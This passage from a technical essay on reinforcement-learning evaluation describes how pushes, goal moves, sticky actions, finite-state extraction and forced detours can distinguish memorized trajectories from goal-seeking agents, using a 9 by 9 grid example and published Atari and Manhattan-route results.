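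Some of the model's mistakes may have come from misreading the grid. The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal values, and found that an average of 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed grid. But a wrong move will sometimes be right in a faulty reconstruction by chance, and overall the model's moves fitted the true grid better than the reconstructed one (87% against 83%). Before attributing a low score to misreading, an experimenter should check how many of the wrong moves would be right in a reconstruction of an unrelated grid.

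## Ruling out a memorized trajectory

The replay comparison uses a recording of the agent's earlier moves to represent an agent that ignores the push. Some trained agents may be little more than such a recording. If the start, layout and goal never changed during training, a fixed list of moves would have earned the full reward, and so would a policy with useful actions only for the squares along one route. Neither keeps anything at a reference state, but in an undisturbed episode both look like an agent heading for its goal.

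### Four policies on one route

Take an open grid of 9 by 9 squares, with the agent's start at (1, 1) in the bottom left and the goal at (9, 9) in the top right. In every training episode, the agent goes 8 squares right and then 8 squares up. At least four policies produce this route:

- A plays back a fixed list of 16 moves, whatever it observes.
- B has an action for each square on the route and stands still everywhere else.
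- C goes to the square (9, 9), moving right first and then up.
- D goes to the goal object, wherever that is.

The experimenter steps in after the fourth move, when the agent is at (5, 1) and A's list has four moves right and eight moves up remaining. The table shows where each policy ends up, given plenty of time:

| Change after the fourth move | A: fixed list | B: route squares only | C: fixed place | D: goal object |
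|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) |
| Goal moved to (3, 7) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (3, 7) |
| Agent pushed up to (5, 3) | (9, 9) | (5, 3) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) |
| Agent pushed back to (3, 1) | (7, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) |
| Agent put at (3, 3), goal at (3, 7) | (7, 9) | (3, 3) | (9, 9) | (3, 7) |

Only the last change distinguishes all four policies. Moving only the goal distinguishes D from the other three but does not tell those three apart, so an agent that walks to the goal's old square in a familiar maze may be seeking that square or repeating a memorized sequence of moves. The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues reached the corner in mazes they had never seen, which no single memorized sequence could achieve.

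Pushing the agent up to (5, 3) fails to expose A because the list now contains two upward moves too many. The episode ends at the goal before A makes them, and if it didn't, the top wall would absorb them. In general, a push of *dx* squares to the right and *dy* squares up leaves A at

(min(9, 9 + *dx*), min(9, 9 + *dy*)).

The walls therefore hide the effect of any push towards the corner where the route ends, while the effect of a push left or down remains fully visible. An experimenter should push the agent away from those walls, or train it on a route that ends in the open.

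The position of the moved goal matters too, because if C went up first instead of right, it would walk from (3, 3) straight into the goal at (3, 7) and look like D.

If an agent has no memory and no step counter or similar way to tell the time, B is the version of memorization to worry about. A recurrent network could have learned either version.

A real network also won't behave exactly like B, because it computes some action for every picture, including those that weren't in its training. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agents did mostly stand still after changes to the board, but a network on this grid might respond to (5, 3) much as it does to (5, 1), go right until it meets the route again at (9, 3), and then go up. It would look like C after a small push but might get lost after a larger one, so the experimenter should try several distances.

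### The Brute

Fixed lists of moves can also succeed in games that people find hard. The standard Atari games are deterministic, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reports how well a program called the Brute exploits this. The Brute keeps a tree of all its past sequences of actions and observations. It follows the best sequence found so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one.

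The comparison included DQN, which trains a neural network, and Sarsa(λ), which learned from hand-designed features of the picture. Each played five games for 50 million frames. The researchers then repeated the experiment with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one:

| Game | Brute, standard game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, standard game | DQN, sticky actions |
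|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the standard games, the Brute beat both learning algorithms at Asterix and Space Invaders. In an earlier study with a different protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. High scores in a deterministic game are therefore poor evidence that an agent responds to what it sees.

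With sticky actions, the action *A*ₜ that the game carries out is

*A*ₜ = *a* with probability 1 − ς, or *a*ₜ₋₁ with probability ς,

where *a* is the action the agent has just chosen and *a*ₜ₋₁ is the previous one. The researchers set ς to 0.25. An agent that chooses an action for every four frames will nearly always see it take effect, since the chance of four repeats in a row is 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. Most of the disturbances are delays of a frame or two. They cost DQN at most 11% of its score in any of the five games, and Sarsa(λ) at most 19%. The Brute lost at least 62% in every game.

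The histories the Brute looks up include observations, so it isn't strictly blind. But in a deterministic game each list of actions leads to only one series of pictures, so the pictures add nothing to the list. After an unexpected repeat of an action, the Brute's history is often one it has never stored, and it then has no better basis for choosing an action than B does at (3, 3).

Random starting states don't expose memorized play. Some researchers started test episodes with a random number of idle actions, or with a position taken from a human's game. But the game is still deterministic after the start, so a program can learn one list of actions per starting state. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the idle actions have no effect.

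Replacing some actions with random ones disturbs the whole episode, but it may do too much damage. In Q\*bert, a single wrong jump can take the character off the edge of the pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can choose to do nothing just before the character lands on the edge, and the game will probably stop repeating the jump before the character goes over.

Sticky actions can also fail to detect a memorized trajectory. Repeating the previous action makes no difference to a policy that always chooses the same one, such as "press right" in CoinRun. On the 9 by 9 grid, A's list changes direction only once. If the first move goes through, A loses an upward move only when the game repeats "right" at the turn, so it still reaches the goal in 75% of episodes. Moving the agent back two squares reveals every time that A is replaying a list.

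### What changed in evaluation

A new version of the Atari software added sticky actions in 2017, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommended them for both training and testing. The paper reported scores for DQN and Sarsa(λ) on 60 games with sticky actions. These scores were lower than earlier published results only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

Not all researchers have followed the recommendation. Blüml and colleagues used repeated actions in their 2025 tests of altered games, but the 2018 and 2021 studies in the next few paragraphs mostly used deterministic Atari games. Procgen instead deals with memorization by letting the experimenter test the agent on levels it has never played.

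Both changes make a memorized trajectory less likely to earn a high score. They don't show what the agent restores, because random repeats don't target any particular variable and researchers usually report only a total score.

### Reducing a network to a machine

A recurrent network doesn't store its strategy in a readable tree as the Brute does. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) therefore converts trained networks into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite number of states, each with an action attached, and a rule that picks the next state from the current state and the observation. If the next state never depends on the observation, the machine is open-loop.

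The conversion takes four steps:

1. Train a recurrent network on the game.
2. Train two smaller networks to compress its memory and its picture features into short codes, in which each element can only be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert these into the original network, let it play, and record which codes follow which.
4. Merge states that are equivalent.

In three artificial tasks with known solutions, the method recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 settings. Koul and colleagues then applied it to six deterministic Atari games. In Freeway and Bowling, the final machine had only one observation symbol, so the picture did not affect its actions. The Freeway machine always pressed up and scored 21, well short of DQN's 32. The Bowling machine played an opening series of actions and then repeated a loop. It scored 60, while the published scores for two standard learning algorithms were about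 42.

Pong looked like the opposite case. The agent won 21–0 and chose each action from the current observation alone, so it didn't need any memory.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) skipped merging equivalent states because that step had grouped together very different moments of a game. They looked for decision points, the states where the next step depends on the observation. At each decision point they removed the branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most used branch instead. If the score held up, they made the removal permanent.

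In all seven deterministic Atari games studied, this removed every decision point without lowering the score. The Pong machine, for example, had one decision point, which it passed once per round. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the machine took a different branch for each. Either branch would have won the point. Networks trained with a second algorithm gave the same result.

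Danesh and colleagues showed that the networks could have earned the same score without branching on observations, but not that they had memorized their games. One Boxing machine had 1,274 states and 1,270 different observations, so it was close to a recording of a single game, with a state for almost every moment. In Ms. Pac-Man, no transition occurred more than four times in an episode. If nothing in a game ever varies, a recording will score as well as the player who made it. Danesh and colleagues point out that a network needn't learn an open-loop policy just because one exists, and that most of their unpruned machines did branch on observations.

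In the two Pong results, one machine used only the picture and the other didn't need it, yet both played perfectly. In an undisturbed deterministic game, the picture and the time elapsed carry much the same information, just as A and B make the same moves on an undisturbed route. Moving the ball or the paddle partway through a rally would change the picture but not the time elapsed. If the original network then brings its paddle back into line with the ball and the pruned machine doesn't, the original network was using the picture. Neither study reports such a test.

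Danesh and colleagues also studied three control tasks with randomness, and in these the observations mattered. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, pruning left 184 of 195 decision points in one machine and 230 of 249 in another. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, two decision points remained. The machine pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right.

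### Forced detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, disturbed models that give driving directions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on routes between taxi pickup and dropoff points in Manhattan. Each training sequence gives the start, the destination and a list of turns, and the model learns to predict the next turn. Although it doesn't learn from rewards, it produces one action at a time, and a detour takes it off its route just as a push does.

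Without detours, the models gave valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of start and destination. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. The researchers then replaced some of the turns with random legal ones that still left a way to reach the destination. When each step had a 1% chance of a detour, the shortest-path model completed 69% of its routes. It completed 8% when the chance was 10%, and none when it was 50%.

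The drop at a 1% chance of a detour per turn suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail. The shortest-path training routes average about 38 turns, so roughly 0.99³⁸, or 68%, of routes would contain no detour, which is almost exactly the share the model completed. The estimate is rough because routes differ in length and some random turns will have matched the model's own choice.

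A model trained on random walks through the city did far better. It completed 97% of its routes when half the turns were random and 74% when three-quarters were. It had also trained on more data with a larger network, but network size doesn't explain the difference, because an equally large network trained on slight variations of shortest paths broke down as badly as the shortest-path model. The random walks covered many more combinations of position and destination, including ones that a sensible route would never reach. Vafa and colleagues saw the same contrast in the board game Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games coped with forced moves and one trained on championship games failed at once.

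They also propose a check that needs no detour. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a model that tracks its position should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-path model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model scored 0.50, which is consistent with how the two models handled detours.

Later results suggest that this check can't replace the detours. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the same random walks, but went through the data six times instead of once. When three-quarters of the turns were random, the standard version completed 85% of its routes, so some of the earlier weakness came from too little training. Two versions with additional training objectives completed 95%. A third version scored only 0.32 on their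 variant of the consistency check, compared with 0.65 for the standard version, but completed slightly more routes (87%).

The shortest-path model had not memorized particular trips, since no pair of start and destination appeared in both training and testing. But it had learned to continue shortest paths, and a route with a detour is not one. An agent can therefore handle new goals well and still recover badly from a disturbance. The model's failures after detours are capability failures, because nothing suggests it was heading for a different destination.

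### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization also yields a probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent. If the mixture of agents and the mixture of devices start with equal weight, that probability is

*p*_agt(τ) / (*p*_agt(τ) + *p*_dev(τ)).

In the 20 by 20 grid, the agent mixture contains one agent for each possible target square, plus one that seeks the goal's actual position, all weighted equally. Each agent takes a random action some fraction ε of the time, and the calculation averages over every ε from 0 to 1. A device responds only to the type of cell in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square. Its response to each type is fixed, except that it also takes some random actions.

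The researchers generated four types of path by rule:

| Path | −log *p*_agt | −log *p*_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions: random start, straight to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: goal moved, straight to its old square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: 50 random steps, joining the old route if it crosses it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
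| Robust: goal moved, straight to its new square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Smaller values in the middle columns mean a more probable path. The calculation correctly separates the lost walker from the other three, but it gives 0.9999 whether the path ends at the goal's old square or its new one.

It also has trouble with a system that follows a fixed list of moves. After the experimenter puts A at (3, 3), A goes four squares right and six up before hitting the wall. That is a shortest path to (7, 9), and since every square counts as a possible goal, the path fits an agent whose goal is (7, 9). The devices are a weak alternative explanation because they can't count their moves, so A would probably pass as an agent on this one path.

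Several pushes would reveal a memorized trajectory. A's endpoint shifts with each push away from the corner, whereas a policy that seeks a place keeps returning to the same square. The experimenter could score all the disturbed paths together and require one goal to account for all of them. Adding fixed lists of moves to the devices would also help, but the number of possible lists grows very quickly with their length. With four actions, there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, lists of 16 moves.

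Langosco and colleagues mention other limits. Deciding in advance how much weight each goal deserves is hard, and the division into agents and devices doesn't suit systems made up of several agents.

### Recovery is not generalization

A policy that recovers from every push is closed-loop, but it may still have memorized which action to take in each situation. On the 9 by 9 grid, a table with 81 entries, one action for each square, can bring the agent to (9, 9) from anywhere. A table with an entry for each pair of different agent and goal squares, or 81 × 80 = 6,480 entries, can also bring the agent to the goal when the goal moves. Pushing the agent or moving the goal on this open grid could not distinguish this larger table from a policy that works out a route.

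An agent's recoveries are equally real whether it looks up each action in a table or computes it. A simple thermostat is hardly more than a table with two entries, and it controls temperature. Likewise, an agent that cancels every disturbance to its distance from the goal controls that distance.

Changing the layout helps show whether an agent has only memorized how to recover on one layout. If the experimenter can block any combination of the 79 squares that hold neither the agent nor the goal, there are 2⁷⁹, or about 6 × 10²³, possible layouts, too many for any network to store one by one. An agent that recovers on random new layouts must therefore be using something the layouts have in common. If it recovers only on its training layout, it still controls its position there, but there is no reason to expect it to do so elsewhere.

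Agents in large games may fall somewhere in between. When Danesh and colleagues tried their method on Atari games with added randomness, the machines were too large to read, and different episodes shared only some of their states. They raise two possible explanations. The method may not work well in such games, or the networks may have stored many open-loop patterns and matched each new observation to the closest one. An agent of the second kind would respond to a disturbance by switching to another pattern, and its recovery would depend on whether it had a suitable one. Its success should therefore drop as the disturbed states become less like those in training.

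### Combining the results

Each disturbance rules out some explanations, and the pattern across several of them narrows the field further. The pushes in this table lead away from any wall that could absorb them:

| Pushed back along the route | Pushed off the route | Goal moved, agent not pushed | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses by the size of the push | Misses by the size of the push | Ignores the change | A fixed list of actions |
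| Reaches the end of the route | Gets stuck or wanders | Ignores the change | Actions tied to familiar squares; the goal remains unknown |
| Reaches the end of the route | Reaches the end of the route | Ignores the change | Control of position, or of distance to some feature of that place |
| Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | Goes to the new position | Control of distance to the goal, or to something that moved with it |
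| Reaches the goal | Gets stuck or wanders | Goes to the new position | Pursuit of the goal, but only from familiar states |

One clean recovery that the replay would have missed is enough to rule out a fixed list of actions, because a fixed list can't respond to anything. A failure to recover is much weaker evidence for memorization, since a low score can have other causes. To support the first row of the table, the misses should match the size and direction of each push, as they do for A.

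A goal seeker with memory can look like a place seeker for a while if the experimenter moves the goal out of its sight, so the third row requires a change the agent can see. If the experimenter ran every test on the training layout, all five conclusions apply only to that layout.

An agent can also mix these policies within one episode. Suppose it plays back its first eight moves from a list and only then starts to look for the goal. If the experimenter moves the goal to (3, 7) after the fourth move, this agent carries on to (9, 1), turns round, and reaches the goal 16 moves after the change. The shortest path from (5, 1) takes 8. The agent ends in the same position as D, so a score based on final position would miss the memorized opening. The eight extra moves reveal it, as do the four moves to the right immediately after the change. An experimenter can find out where the list ends by disturbing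 the agent at several different steps and comparing its next few moves with the replay each time.
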